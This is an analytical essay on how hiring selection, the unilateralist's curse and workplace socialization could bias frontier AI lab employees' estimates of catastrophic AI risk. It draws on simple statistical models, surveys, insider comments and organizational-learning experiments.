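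If the threshold is 10%, the lower half of the distribution joins. The average of the lower half of a normal distribution is 0.80 standard deviations below the mean, so joiners have average log-odds of about −3.0, which corresponds to a probability of 4.8%. Their standard deviation is 0.60, 40% smaller than the pool's. For people who stay away, the corresponding probability is 20%, about four times as high, even if both groups have seen the same evidence.

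| Joining threshold | Share of the pool that joins | Joiners centre on | Reduction in spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 2.9% | 52% |
| 10% | 50% | 4.8% | 40% |
| 20% | 79% | 7.2% | 24% |

Even a loose threshold can have an effect. At 20%, nearly four-fifths of the pool would be willing to join, but those who do still centre on a lower figure than the whole pool.

*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an October 2025 LessWrong essay by VojtaKovarik, considers what selective hiring allows a company to do. In the essay's example, a company that cares only about money would rather take a 10% risk of ending the world than lose 20% of its market share, because the end of the world is no worse for it than bankruptcy. Its employees will not object if it has hired selectively.

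The essay also mentions hiring people who are too shy to speak up. Staff at such a company might estimate the risk correctly and still not prevent it, and a survey of their beliefs would not reveal the problem. The author presents these mechanisms as possibilities, not as a description of how AI companies behave. In the comments, the author warns against explaining away every negative result by supposing that the selection must be more indirect, for example through interviews for "culture fit".

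### When is the shift an error?

The joiners' lower estimates are an error only if the pool was right. Suppose the true risk is 10% and people's estimates differ only because of random mistakes. Each joiner is then, on average, as accurate as anyone else in the pool. Their average squared error in log-odds is 1, the same as the pool's, because the lower half of the distribution is a mirror image of the upper half. But the joiners' errors are all underestimates, so averaging does not cancel them out. The average estimate of 1,000 joiners would have about the same expected squared error as the average of 1.6 people drawn at random from the pool.

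If the true risk is instead 4.8%, the joiners are right on average and the pool is too worried. The joiners might also be right because they know more. If people who have worked with the technology have learned that some dangers are exaggerated, and so are more willing to join, the threshold would gather the best-informed people in one place. A low average among staff fits all these explanations, so it cannot by itself show that selection has made a lab overconfident.

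People might also sort by how much risk they will accept. If everyone in the pool puts the risk at 10%, and only those willing to accept that risk join, the staff will have the same beliefs about it as everyone else. This sorting introduces no factual error, but it means that people with an unusually high tolerance for risk will decide on behalf of others who have less.

People who join to work on safety, and only if they put the risk above 10%, would shift the average in the opposite direction, with their estimates centred on 20%. If half of a lab's staff joined for this reason and half because they thought the risk was low, their errors would roughly cancel when averaged. The lab's decisions might still be biased if one group had more say.

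A sharp threshold probably exaggerates the effect, because people also choose jobs for pay, colleagues, location and interest in the work. One commenter on *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, who writes as an OpenAI employee, says that for most people a job is just a job. The commenter adds that hiring only people who share a company's outlook is much harder, and that OpenAI had roughly doubled in size each year. They think such fast growth inevitably splinters a company's culture, as groups of recruits from Google or Amazon bring their old employers' habits with them.

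Suppose that risk estimates have a correlation of only −0.3 with people's willingness to join, and that the more willing half of the pool joins. The joiners' estimates centre on 8.0% instead of 4.8%, and their spread is 3% narrower than the pool's. A study that looked for unusually similar colleagues would probably miss this effect. Yet if the true risk is 10%, the average estimate of 1,000 joiners is only as accurate as that of about 17 random members of the pool.

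### How worried people can be a selected group

Several prominent people at Anthropic have put the risk above 10%, although the model so far implies that nobody at a lab with a 10% threshold would do so. The same kind of selection can still operate among people who consider AI very dangerous, if they also believe that its developers can manage the danger.

To allow for this, we can divide each person's estimate into two beliefs. The first is about danger, the risk of catastrophe if developers took no special precautions. The second is about manageability, the factor by which developers can reduce the odds of catastrophe. Someone who puts the danger at 50% (odds of 1 to 1) and thinks developers can make the odds 19 times smaller will put the remaining risk at 5% (odds of 1 to 19).

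Suppose the pool centres on a danger of 30% and a reduction factor of 3.9, which leaves a remaining risk of 10%. Assume also that the two beliefs are independent, so how dangerous someone thinks AI is does not predict how well they think solutions will work. If the log-odds of danger and the logarithm of the factor each have a standard deviation of 0.71, the remaining risk has the same distribution as in the simpler model. People join if they put the remaining risk below 10%.

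| Group | Danger | Factor by which developers cut the odds | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 30% | 3.9 | 10% |
| People who stay away | 39% | 2.6 | 20% |
| Joiners | 22% | 5.7 | 4.8% |
| Joiners who put the danger above 30% | 37% | 8.6 | 6.5% |

A quarter of the joiners put the danger above 30%. They are more worried than the typical person in the pool, but they also think developers can reduce the danger more than twice as much as that person does. The two beliefs are uncorrelated in the pool but have a correlation of 0.47 among the joiners. This is Berkson's paradox, and it arises because someone who considers AI extremely dangerous will join only if they have great faith in the precautions, while someone who sees little danger can join without it.

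In this example, the staff who take the danger most seriously are also the most confident of managing it, entirely because people who saw great danger and little hope of managing it did not join. A visitor who noticed this pattern might wrongly conclude that understanding the problem deeply leads to optimism about solving it.

A survey of beliefs about danger alone can almost completely miss this selection. Suppose people in the pool broadly agree about the danger (standard deviation 0.3) and disagree mainly about manageability (standard deviation 0.95). The joiners then put the danger at 28.5%, barely below the pool's 30%, but they think developers can cut the odds by a factor of 8, compared with the pool's 3.9. Their estimate of the remaining risk is again 4.8%. A lab could therefore truthfully report that its staff are as worried as outside experts, even though they share an unusually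 strong belief that the danger is manageable.

Departures would reinforce this pattern if staff applied the same threshold when deciding whether to stay. Suppose two employees come to believe that developers can cut the odds by a factor of only 4. One puts the danger at 37%, so the remaining risk rises to about 13% and the employee leaves. The other puts the danger at 15%, so the remaining risk is about 4% and the employee stays. The lab loses the employee who is more worried about the danger, although both are equally pessimistic about what developers can do.

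Some people join a lab because they find the remaining risk acceptable. Others, like Joe Carlsmith, join partly because they think the lab improves the odds, and they need to believe that the improvement is large enough. People who overestimate it are more likely to join, so this group may also share an error. Only evidence about recruits to frontier labs can show which of these beliefs they hold.

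### The most optimistic founder

Selection also affects who starts a lab. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call a related problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one of several parties can take an action that affects everyone. Even if they all mean well, the party most likely to act is the one with the most optimistic estimate of the consequences, and that estimate is likely to be too optimistic.

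Suppose ten groups are each deciding whether to build a dangerous technology, and each will go ahead only if it puts the risk of catastrophe below 3%. The true risk is 10%, and the groups' estimates are independent and vary as much as those in the joining model. Any one group has only about a 10% chance of underestimating the risk enough to proceed, but there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten will. The lowest of the ten estimates centres on 2.3%. With fifty groups, it is almost certain that at least one will proceed.

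In the joining model, the joiners' average estimate of the risk doesn't depend on the size of the talent pool, but having more potential founders makes the most optimistic of them more optimistic. The two effects can also compound. The curse selects an optimistic founder, whose goals attract people who find the risk acceptable, and those people hire others. If the personality research applies here, the founder's influence on later recruits may be modest, but they would still be joining an organization that exists because its founder's estimate of the risk was unusually low.

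Correlated beliefs change how the curse works. If all ten groups relied on the same evidence and always made the same errors, there would be only a 10% chance that any of them would proceed, since they would have one chance to be wrong instead of ten. But if they were wrong, all ten would proceed and none would object.

The argument also assumes that nothing happens unless someone acts. A founder who believes that others will build the technology anyway is asking whether their own involvement would make it safer. The most optimistic answer is just as likely to be too optimistic. But if rivals would go ahead regardless, the world would face the danger anyway, and the founder's mistake would only add another company competing to build the technology.

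## Do people who join frontier labs already believe the risk can be managed?

The direct evidence on recruits' beliefs comes from insiders' accounts, press reports about hiring, and surveys of AI researchers in general. It suggests these beliefs differ between companies. Many people at OpenAI may have no firm view about extinction. Anthropic's founder and several of its researchers consider the danger large, but think it is better for Anthropic to build advanced AI than to leave it to others.

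### What a person has to believe in order to join

The main argument against working at a frontier lab is that most jobs there make models more capable or the company more successful, which leaves less time to prepare for dangerous systems. Some critics conclude that nobody should do such work until there is a plan for making advanced AI safe.

People who take the danger seriously can give several reasons for joining a lab. Labs hire people to work on safety and security, and give them newer models and more computing power than they would have elsewhere. A careful company at the frontier can also develop safety practices that its rivals copy, and governments may listen to its warnings. A commenter on *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* adds that such a company might take cheap precautions that its replacement would skip, and so show that they are cheap.

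Another common reply, that someone else would do the job anyway, is weaker than it sounds. A lab usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, and if the work is harmful, a better employee does more harm. Labs also compete hard for skilled people, so each additional recruit probably increases how much work gets done.

These reasons require different beliefs about risk.

| Reason for joining | Must the person think the danger is small? | Must the person think developers can make it acceptable? |
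|---|---|---|
| AI will not cause a catastrophe | Yes | No |
| Developers will solve the safety problems in time | No | Yes |
| This lab is more careful than the company that would replace it | No | No, only that the lab improves the odds |
| My own safety work will help | No | No, only that the job does more good than harm |
| Someone else would do the job anyway | No | No |
| The work is interesting or well paid | No | No, and the person may have no view |

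Only the second reason requires believing that the risk can be managed, so joining a lab does not by itself show that someone believes this. Suppose a security engineer thinks that a lab raises the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 22%, and that good security would lower it to 21.9%. The engineer could reasonably take the job while believing that the danger is large, that nobody has it under control and that the world would be better off without the company. Joe Carlsmith gave the third reason in the table for joining Anthropic, and he also believed that no company has an adequate plan.

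The argument against joining applies mainly to jobs that make models more capable, so people who accept it should be rarer among staff who train models than among safety researchers. A lab's safety researchers could therefore start out more worried than its other staff, before seeing any internal evidence.

### Who refuses to join OpenAI?

An OpenAI employee who posts as leogao said in comments on *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* that for most people a job is just a job. The same employee called selective hiring "very real", meaning mainly that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI. Others who care a great deal about the risk do join, but often find the work very stressful and leave.

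Leogao guessed that the vast majority of people at OpenAI do not consider extinction a serious possibility. Leogao also thought that probably a majority do not even take artificial general intelligence (AGI) seriously, although building it is the company's stated aim. AGI has no agreed definition, but it usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

Leogao's comments are one insider's guess and include no figures. Leogao had worked at OpenAI for several years and could compare many colleagues, but employees mostly know the people on nearby teams, and staff who worry may keep quiet about it. The comments date from 2025, and the company and the technology have changed a great deal since then.

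Leogao thought it normal for employees not to share their leaders' convictions, and doubted that the average Amazon employee has strong opinions about delivery drones. Another commenter replied that OpenAI had not always been like this, and that people with strong opinions about safety had left while others like them had stopped applying because of the signals the company sent. Both could be right, since departures would change the staff faster at a company that was also hiring many people who had never thought much about safety.

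Even if many worried candidates refuse to join frontier labs, their refusals could explain little of the lack of concern among staff. Suppose that 20% of qualified candidates take the risk of extinction seriously. If none of them refused to join because of it, 80% of the staff would be unconcerned. If half of them refused, the figure would rise to 89%. In both cases, a visitor would say that the vast majority of staff do not take the risk seriously. To know how much refusals matter, one would have to know what share of qualified candidates were worried to begin with.

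According to leogao, many people at OpenAI want to achieve something great in machine learning, enjoy writing code or like being part of something important. Leogao thinks that quite a few, especially senior people, no longer work for the money. Some justify their work by saying that another company would do it otherwise. None of these motives implies that the person has compared an estimate of the risk with a threshold, as everyone in the joining model does. If most recruits have never estimated the risk, selection may not have biased their opinions about catastrophe, but those opinions would also add little to the company's judgment.

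### How did Anthropic choose its early staff?

Anthropic made more deliberate efforts to hire people who suited its mission. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post investigation from that November, based on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the company. According to former employees and an archived careers page from 2022, recruits had to pass a "culture interview", even for back-office and policy jobs. A hiring manager texted an unsuccessful candidate that it was "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview".

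The effect of such an interview depends on what the interviewers look for. If they favour people who worry about AI, the company's staff will consider the danger larger than other researchers do. If they favour people who agree with the company's strategy, they will tend to reject anyone who thinks building advanced AI is indefensible, and the staff will share a belief that it can be justified. Interviewers might also only check whether a candidate is pleasant to work with, which would have little effect on beliefs about risk. The hiring manager's joke suggests that commitment to the mission mattered, but a single text message cannot show how often it decided who was hired.

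Dario Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021 with six others, most of them from OpenAI. In a 2022 internal memo that became public through court records, he put the chance that AGI would lead to "the destruction or permanent stunting of humanity" at 20 to 30%. He also wrote that truly capable AI seemed more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

The memo is important because it was written before the company's commercial success, and for colleagues rather than customers or politicians. It is hard to square with the idea that Amodei built the company because he thought the risk was low. It is less informative about how far he thought Anthropic could reduce the risk. A founder with this estimate might expect the company to cut the risk from 30% to 2%, or only to 28%. Someone who expected others to build AGI regardless could see either reduction as reason enough to found a lab.

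A leader who says such things to staff may also influence who wants to work there. People who find a 20% risk absurd have a reason to go elsewhere, and so do people who think a 20% risk is reason to stop. As in the joining model, those who remain would tend to be people who take the danger seriously and still consider the work justified.

The Post's interviews are consistent with such a pattern. They describe Anthropic's staff as believing that AI will inevitably surpass humans and that the company knows what is best for the world. One former employee, who left in 2026, said a pervasive view was that "we're going to be the responsible ones", and that it was therefore responsible for the company to acquire more power. However, the interviews describe people who already worked there, so they cannot show what anyone believed when they joined.

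Some recruits come from organisations whose staff already worry about catastrophic AI. Carlsmith's previous employer, Open Philanthropy, funds work on AI safety. In the organisers' survey of attendees at a February 2026 summit on existential risk, one respondent said that most AI safety fellowships act as internship programmes for the labs. By the time a lab interviews them, people who take this route have usually accepted that AI could be disastrous, but not necessarily that a lab can prevent the disaster.

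None of this evidence describes how Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI choose their staff. Anthropic's archived careers page dates from when the company was far smaller, and faster hiring may since have made the culture interview less selective.

### What do staff say in public?

Jacob Coxon's account of his colleagues appears to contradict leogao's. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of training models there and at OpenAI, he wrote that the people developing AI sincerely think it might kill everyone before the decade is over. He also said in the post, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, that many executives and senior researchers use more moderate language in the press than in private.

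The two accounts may describe different people. Leogao estimated the views of OpenAI's whole workforce, including those who do not do research. Coxon had worked on a core research team at each company, mentioned senior researchers in particular, and also thought that OpenAI's staff had failed to absorb the stakes. He wrote almost a year after leogao, and some people may have become more worried in that time. Both accounts would be accurate if a worried group of researchers worked alongside a larger group of people who seldom thought about extinction.

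Common Dreams reported that other researchers, including Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, supported Coxon's warning. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. These statements show that some people at frontier labs have high estimates of the risk, but not that they are typical, because someone who thinks the risk is negligible has less reason to post about it.

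More employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support developing tools to slow AI research when necessary. The 1,386 signatories agree that there is "a real risk" that AI will advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. We can't tell from this number what proportion of lab staff share that view, because nobody knows how many employees considered signing and decided against it. Some who declined may have agreed about the danger but objected to the proposed remedy.

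The statement is better evidence of whether these employees think the risk can be managed than a list of p(doom) estimates would be. Its signatories say that the world currently lacks the means to pace AI development deliberately, and that competition discourages any one company from slowing down alone. One of them wrote that people can benefit from AI "while managing its risks, but only if we build the tools" to control the pace. These employees may think that the danger is manageable with help from governments, but doubt that their own companies can manage it alone.

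### What can surveys of AI researchers show?

Surveys reach many more people than journalists do, but few of their respondents work at frontier labs. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey. In the summer of 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers, and it analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number invited. The reported response rate of 7.6% appears to count everyone who began the questionnaire.

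| Survey respondents | Number | Share of those invited | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of AI papers, 2024 | 4,260 | 7.6% began, about 4% counted | 3.4% named existential risk as their greatest worry |
| Authors of AI papers, 2023 | 2,778 | about 14% | Half gave extinction or similarly severe disempowerment a chance of 5% or more |
| AI experts, mostly academics, published 2025 | 111 | 10% | 43% agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks |
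| People attending the summit on existential risk, 2026 | 59 | unknown | Median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 |

O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand. Only 3.4% of answers mentioned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use and 8.8% for misinformation. Another 4.0% concerned the alignment or control of AI. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam), a member of the team adds that the existential risk figure was about the same in academia and industry.

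This similarity does not show whether frontier labs attract people with unusual beliefs about extinction, because "industry" here includes every kind of company and O'Donovan and colleagues do not report results for frontier labs separately. If 50 of their respondents worked at such labs, we would expect fewer than two of them to name existential risk at the overall rate. Even if lab staff were three times as likely to name it, the expected number would be only five, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

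Researchers working in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. This is weak evidence that people in industry are less concerned overall, though they might have had public worries about jobs or privacy in mind rather than extinction.

The 51% of respondents who considered AGI inevitable were more likely than the rest to name existential risk or alignment as their chief worry (about 5% compared with 1%), and much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. If frontier labs attract people who believe in AGI, their staff could be both more worried about extinction and keener on rapid progress than other researchers. However, the same individuals need not hold both views, and leogao's guess implies that many OpenAI staff do not believe in AGI.

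The 2023 *Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gave a very different impression because it asked for a probability. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half of the respondents put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5% or more. The two surveys are compatible, since a researcher can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry most about criminals using AI next year. The 3.4% figure therefore does not show that almost everyone else considers the risk negligible.

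The wording of the 2023 survey may also have affected who answered. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of roughly 20,000 researchers invited. He told Scientific American that he declined because many of the questions were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Some asked respondents to assume that researchers will eventually build a machine that can outperform humans at every task. If other sceptics declined for the same reason, the results overstate researchers' concern. O'Donovan and colleagues also object that asking experts for predictions conceals how uncertain they are.

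*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* is more useful for comparing beliefs about danger and control. Severin Field asked respondents to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average for "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" was 3.57 in industry, 3.27 in academia and 1.57 among AI safety researchers. For "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", the averages were 2.71, 2.93 and 1.29.

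People in industry were somewhat more inclined than academics to call the risks exaggerated, but no more confident that they could switch off a misbehaving AI. This is weak evidence. The survey had 18 respondents from industry and 10 safety researchers, and apparently not all of them rated the statements. Every published average for industry is a multiple of one-fourteenth, and every one for safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only 14 people from industry and 7 safety researchers answered. Most of the safety researchers had been in the same fellowship as Field.

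Field found that respondents' answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that they could switch off a badly behaved AI. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation, and were more likely to work on safety. The reported outlook at Anthropic, which combines great concern about catastrophe with confidence in the company, fits neither cluster well. Field would not have identified this outlook from the survey questions, because a person can doubt that an off switch will always work and still trust a careful developer to find a better safeguard.

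The 59 people from the 2026 summit had a much higher median estimate, at 25%, but their estimates ranged from 5% to 95%. They work on reducing existential risk, so they already considered the subject important. Comparing them with lab staff would not measure the effect of joining a lab, because both groups selected themselves and some people may belong to both.

More recent opinion seems to favour caution. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development. But many people inside the labs also want to be able to slow down, so a preference for caution does not distinguish those who refuse to join from those who accept. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews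 with 25 leading figures in the field, including frontier lab researchers, but the interviews were about automating AI research.

### Do joiners think the risk is low, or manageable?

The claim that joiners think the risk is low is plausible for much of OpenAI's staff, if having no serious concern counts as thinking it low. The evidence is mainly leogao's guess, weakly supported by the surveys of industry researchers. The claim is wrong about Amodei and the Anthropic researchers who have published their estimates. Nanda's estimate shows only that Google DeepMind has at least one exception, and there is no comparable evidence about recruits to Meta or xAI.

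The claim that joiners think the risk is manageable has less direct support. Amodei publicly expressed something like this belief when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Slashdot quotes him promising to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems are safe and will remain under human control. The promise makes sense only if enough time would produce that confidence. But Carlsmith and Hubinger, who both work at Anthropic, say that it has no adequate plan for the most dangerous systems. The statements of worried staff best fit a narrower belief, that the outcome will be better if their company takes part.

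Researchers could test both claims by questioning people before they decide whether to join a lab, then comparing those who joined with those who declined. They would need to ask for three estimates of the chance of catastrophe: with no special precautions by developers, with the precautions developers are likely to take, and with those likely precautions but without the lab in question.

| If joiners differ from refusers mainly because they | their estimates would be |
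|---|---|
| think the danger is small | lower even without precautions |
| think developers can manage the danger | similar without precautions, but lower with them |
| think this lab improves the odds | similar with and without precautions, but higher if the lab did not exist |
| accept more risk, or choose jobs for other reasons | similar in all three cases |

The questionnaire should also let people answer that they have never thought about it. If leogao is right, this might be the most common answer among recruits to OpenAI, and forcing them to give a number would record opinions they do not hold.

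A list of people who received job offers would leave out those who never applied, and leogao's comments suggest that many of the most worried people are in that group. A better study would start with doctoral students, engineers and AI safety fellows, and record where they work two or three years later. Suppose, as earlier, that people's risk estimates have a modest correlation of −0.3 with willingness to join, so that joiners centre on 8% and refusers on 12%. About 65 people in each group would then give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 2% of those questioned later joined a frontier lab, researchers would need about 3,250 respondents, fewer than O'Donovan and colleagues had. Separate results for each lab would require several times as many.

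A lab could also test whether its interviews select for certain beliefs about risk. It could invite all applicants to answer the same questions for an outside researcher, who would keep the answers from the interviewers. If applicants who gave high estimates of the risk did as well in the interviews as equally qualified applicants who gave low ones, any difference between the lab's recruits and other researchers would have to come from who applied and who accepted offers.

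## Does working at a lab change what people believe?

People who join a frontier lab with different views about AI risk may come to agree after working there. No known study has measured the same employees' beliefs before and after they joined. The evidence consists of a model of how organizations learn, experiments on social influence, and the recollections of a few former employees.

### How a workplace can alter belief

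An employee might hear in a company talk that a rival lab is careless, then hear it again from a manager and a colleague. If the manager and colleague are repeating the talk, the employee has heard only one opinion. An employee who counted it as three independent opinions, each doubling the odds that the claim is true, would multiply the odds by eight instead of two.

People who spend their evenings with colleagues have fewer chances to hear anyone disagree, and may fear losing friends as well as a job if they change their minds. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. Many also belonged to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to try to do the most good. In the mid-2010s, the company's future co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei lived in a group house with Holden Karnofsky,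 one of the movement's creators.

In a 2024 ethnographic study, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described how this community had sustained a common outlook through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Its members then took jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organizations. This influence can begin years before someone joins a lab, and it would look like selection in a survey of new recruits. The study is now partly out of date because, according to Nolan, some prominent people in AI safety had openly broken with Anthropic by November 2026, so belonging to the community no longer implies supporting the company.

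Secrecy can also make beliefs more uniform. Employees who cannot discuss an unreleased model with outsiders can only check their conclusions with colleagues. They may also dismiss an outsider's objection by assuming that the outsider would agree if given more information. The assumption is sometimes right, but secrecy prevents anyone from testing it. Secrecy between teams could have the opposite effect, because people who cannot see each other's work are less able to copy each other's conclusions. *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese translation of a profile in The Information, says that Amodei made many of his team's code repositories and Slack channels private while still at OpenAI.

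Employees who own shares in a lab all gain if its work goes ahead, so money can bias their judgments in the same direction. Anthropic's stock market listing created hundreds of millionaires, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Amodei worried about people joining for the wrong reasons, and that job candidates faced a blunt question about money. Some employees have promised to give away much of their wealth. Ivan Vendrov, who worked at Anthropic in 2022 and 2023, recalls a recruiter asking him to pledge two-thirds of his equity, as all the co-founders had done. Such pledges reduce the personal gain, but someone who plans to give shares to charity still has a reason to want them to be valuable. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* found that people conformed more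 when they were rewarded for their own accuracy than for the group's. Company shares differ because they reward commercial success whether or not anyone's estimate of the risk is accurate.

### March's model of mutual learning

Newcomers learn from an organization, which can also learn from them. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, used a computer simulation to study both kinds of learning at once. The simulated organization has 50 members and a "code", which stands for its official beliefs and customary ways of doing things. The simulated world has 30 facts, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. For each fact, each member starts with a right belief, a wrong belief or no belief, chosen at random, and the code starts with no beliefs.

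In each period, members learn from the code. If the code contains a belief that a member does not share, the member adopts it with probability p₁, the rate of socialization.

The code also learns from members, but only from those who are right about more facts than it is. If most of these members disagree with the code about a fact, the code adopts their belief with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ, where p₂ measures how readily the code learns and k is the number of these members who disagree minus the number who agree. If p₂ is 0.5, that probability is 50% when k is 1 and 87.5% when k is 3.

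Members learn about the facts only from the code, and the code changes only in response to members' beliefs. Their beliefs therefore converge until they all match the code completely. After that nothing changes, even if some of the shared beliefs are false.

March ran the simulation 80 times for each combination of settings. Faster socialization produced agreement sooner but left the organization with less knowledge. Adopting the code's beliefs usually helps an individual at first, because the code is more accurate than the average member. But the code can improve only by incorporating beliefs from people who disagree with it, and fast socialization brings those people into agreement before that happens. The organization gained the most knowledge when members adopted the code's beliefs slowly and the code incorporated theirs quickly.

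A simpler example shows how much it can matter how quickly a recruit adopts the company's view. A recruit is right about a danger that the company underestimates, and has a 10% chance each month of convincing its leaders. After each failed month, the recruit may give up and adopt the company's view. If the chance of giving up is 90%, the recruit has only an 11% chance of ever convincing the leaders. If the chance of giving up is 10%, the chance of convincing them rises to 53%.

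March also found that a mix of fast and slow learners did better than a group in which everyone learned at the mix's average speed. The slow learners contributed most of the new knowledge, but the fast ones benefited most from it, so nobody has an obvious personal incentive to learn slowly. At a lab, an employee who keeps questioning a common assumption might improve everyone else's judgment while seeming less well informed than colleagues who quickly accepted it.

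### What turnover adds

When March let members leave at random and replaced them with people who had random beliefs, the newcomers knew less on average than those they replaced. Even so, moderate turnover improved the code if socialization was fast, because a few newcomers were right where the code was wrong. If socialization was slow, the organization already had enough disagreement, and turnover made the code worse. In *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which adds more features of real organizations to the model, low turnover also reduced the harm from fast socialization.

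Turnover matters more when the world is changing. In another version of the simulation, each fact had a 2% chance of reversing each period. An organization with no turnover became more accurate at first, but its members eventually agreed on a fixed set of beliefs that went out of date. Fixed beliefs like these lose half their advantage over guessing in about 17 periods. When each member had a 10% chance of being replaced each period, the organization's beliefs remained moderately accurate. AI is changing quickly, so a lab could keep a belief that was well founded when most of its staff adopted it but is no longer true.

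Rapid growth could bring in new beliefs in the same way. Vendrov remembers about forty people in Anthropic's office when he started in late 2022, and Nolan puts the workforce at more than 5,000 in November 2026, so about 99% of the staff have arrived since. However, March warns that turnover helps much less if recruits already resemble the code, and Anthropic's culture interview may select for such recruits.

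March's results also depend on updating the code from the beliefs of members who know more. A lab can find out who is good at predicting benchmark scores, but it cannot yet tell who is right about the chance of a catastrophe. If its leaders learned from the most senior or articulate people instead, slower socialization might preserve disagreement without making the lab's beliefs more accurate.

### Does seeing other people's answers help?

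In March's model, members influence one another only through the code. Experiments allow people to influence each other directly.

In a 2011 experiment in Zurich, 144 students answered factual questions about subjects such as Swiss geography and crime, giving five successive estimates for each. Between estimates, they saw everyone's answers, only the average, or nothing. Seeing other people's answers narrowed the range of estimates and made the students more confident, but it did not make the group's answer more accurate. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* notes that people who learn each other's estimates typically move toward the most common values. A group that started with a bias can then seem to agree on an answer that is far from the truth.

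The individual students did not necessarily do worse. By Page's identity, if the error of a group's average stays the same while the variance of the estimates falls, individuals must have become more accurate on average. An employee might gain from listening to colleagues even if the lab's average estimate becomes no more accurate, and an outsider would be wrong to treat the new agreement as additional evidence.

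Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that exchanging estimates can also improve a group's average. They put 1,360 people into groups of 40 and had them answer each question three times. In decentralized groups, everyone had the same number of contacts and saw those contacts' average estimate. In centralized groups, one person was directly connected to everyone else and so had far more influence. A third set of groups answered without exchanging estimates.

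The decentralized groups' averages became more accurate because people with good first answers tended to change them less. If the true answer is 100 and two people guess 100 and 160, their average is 130. If the first stays at 100 and the second moves to 120, the average falls to 110. In the centralized groups, the outcome depended on whether the person at the centre pulled the others toward or away from the truth.

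### How much can one leader matter?

The risk of giving one person so much influence can be expressed as an effective number of opinions. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, model a group's final estimate as

ω × (the central person's estimate) + (1 − ω) × (the average of everyone's estimates),

where ω is the extra weight on the central person. If people's original errors are independent, average zero and have the same variance σ², the variance of the final estimate is σ²[ω² + (1 − ω²)/n]. Dividing σ² by this variance gives the effective number of opinions, which cannot exceed 1/ω² however large the group is.

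| Extra weight on one person (ω) | 50 people count as | 5,000 people count as | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 5,000 | none |
| 0.1 | 34 | 98 | 100 |
| 1/3 | 7.8 | 9.0 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |

A chief executive whose view received an extra weight of one-third could reduce 5,000 independent opinions to the equivalent of nine, assuming the chief executive is no better informed than anyone else. A leader who knows much more than the staff could improve the group's estimate, even though it would depend heavily on one person.

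Central influence can also help when a few people make extreme guesses. Suppose the right answer is 10, and nine people guess it correctly while a tenth guesses 1,000. The simple average is 109. If the central person is one of the nine and has an extra weight of one-third, the final estimate is 76, which is still poor but closer. The central person is much more likely to be one of the nine than the tenth.

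Almaatouq and colleagues tested this idea by reanalysing four experiments in which 2,885 people, in 99 groups, made numerical estimates. Most distributions of first estimates had a long tail of very high guesses. *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* found a similar pattern in people's first answers to most of 32 questions. In the reanalysis, centralized influence tended to reduce the group's error when the tail was long and increase it when there was little or no tail, so no structure was best for every question.

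Estimates of AI risk also vary enormously, so strong leadership could protect a lab from a few extreme opinions. But the experimenters knew the right answers, while nobody at a lab can check whether the colleague with the highest estimate of the risk is guessing wildly or is the only one who understands the problem.

### When like-minded people exchange arguments

Lab staff give reasons for their opinions, and many of their disagreements are about judgment rather than facts. In this respect they resemble the participants in a 2005 experiment in Colorado by Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie. About 60 people from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs met in ten groups, each drawn from a single city. They discussed a global warming treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and gave their opinions privately before and after the discussions.

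The Boulder groups generally became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Opinions within each group also became more alike. Members gave their final opinions anonymously, so they were probably not just being polite to each other.

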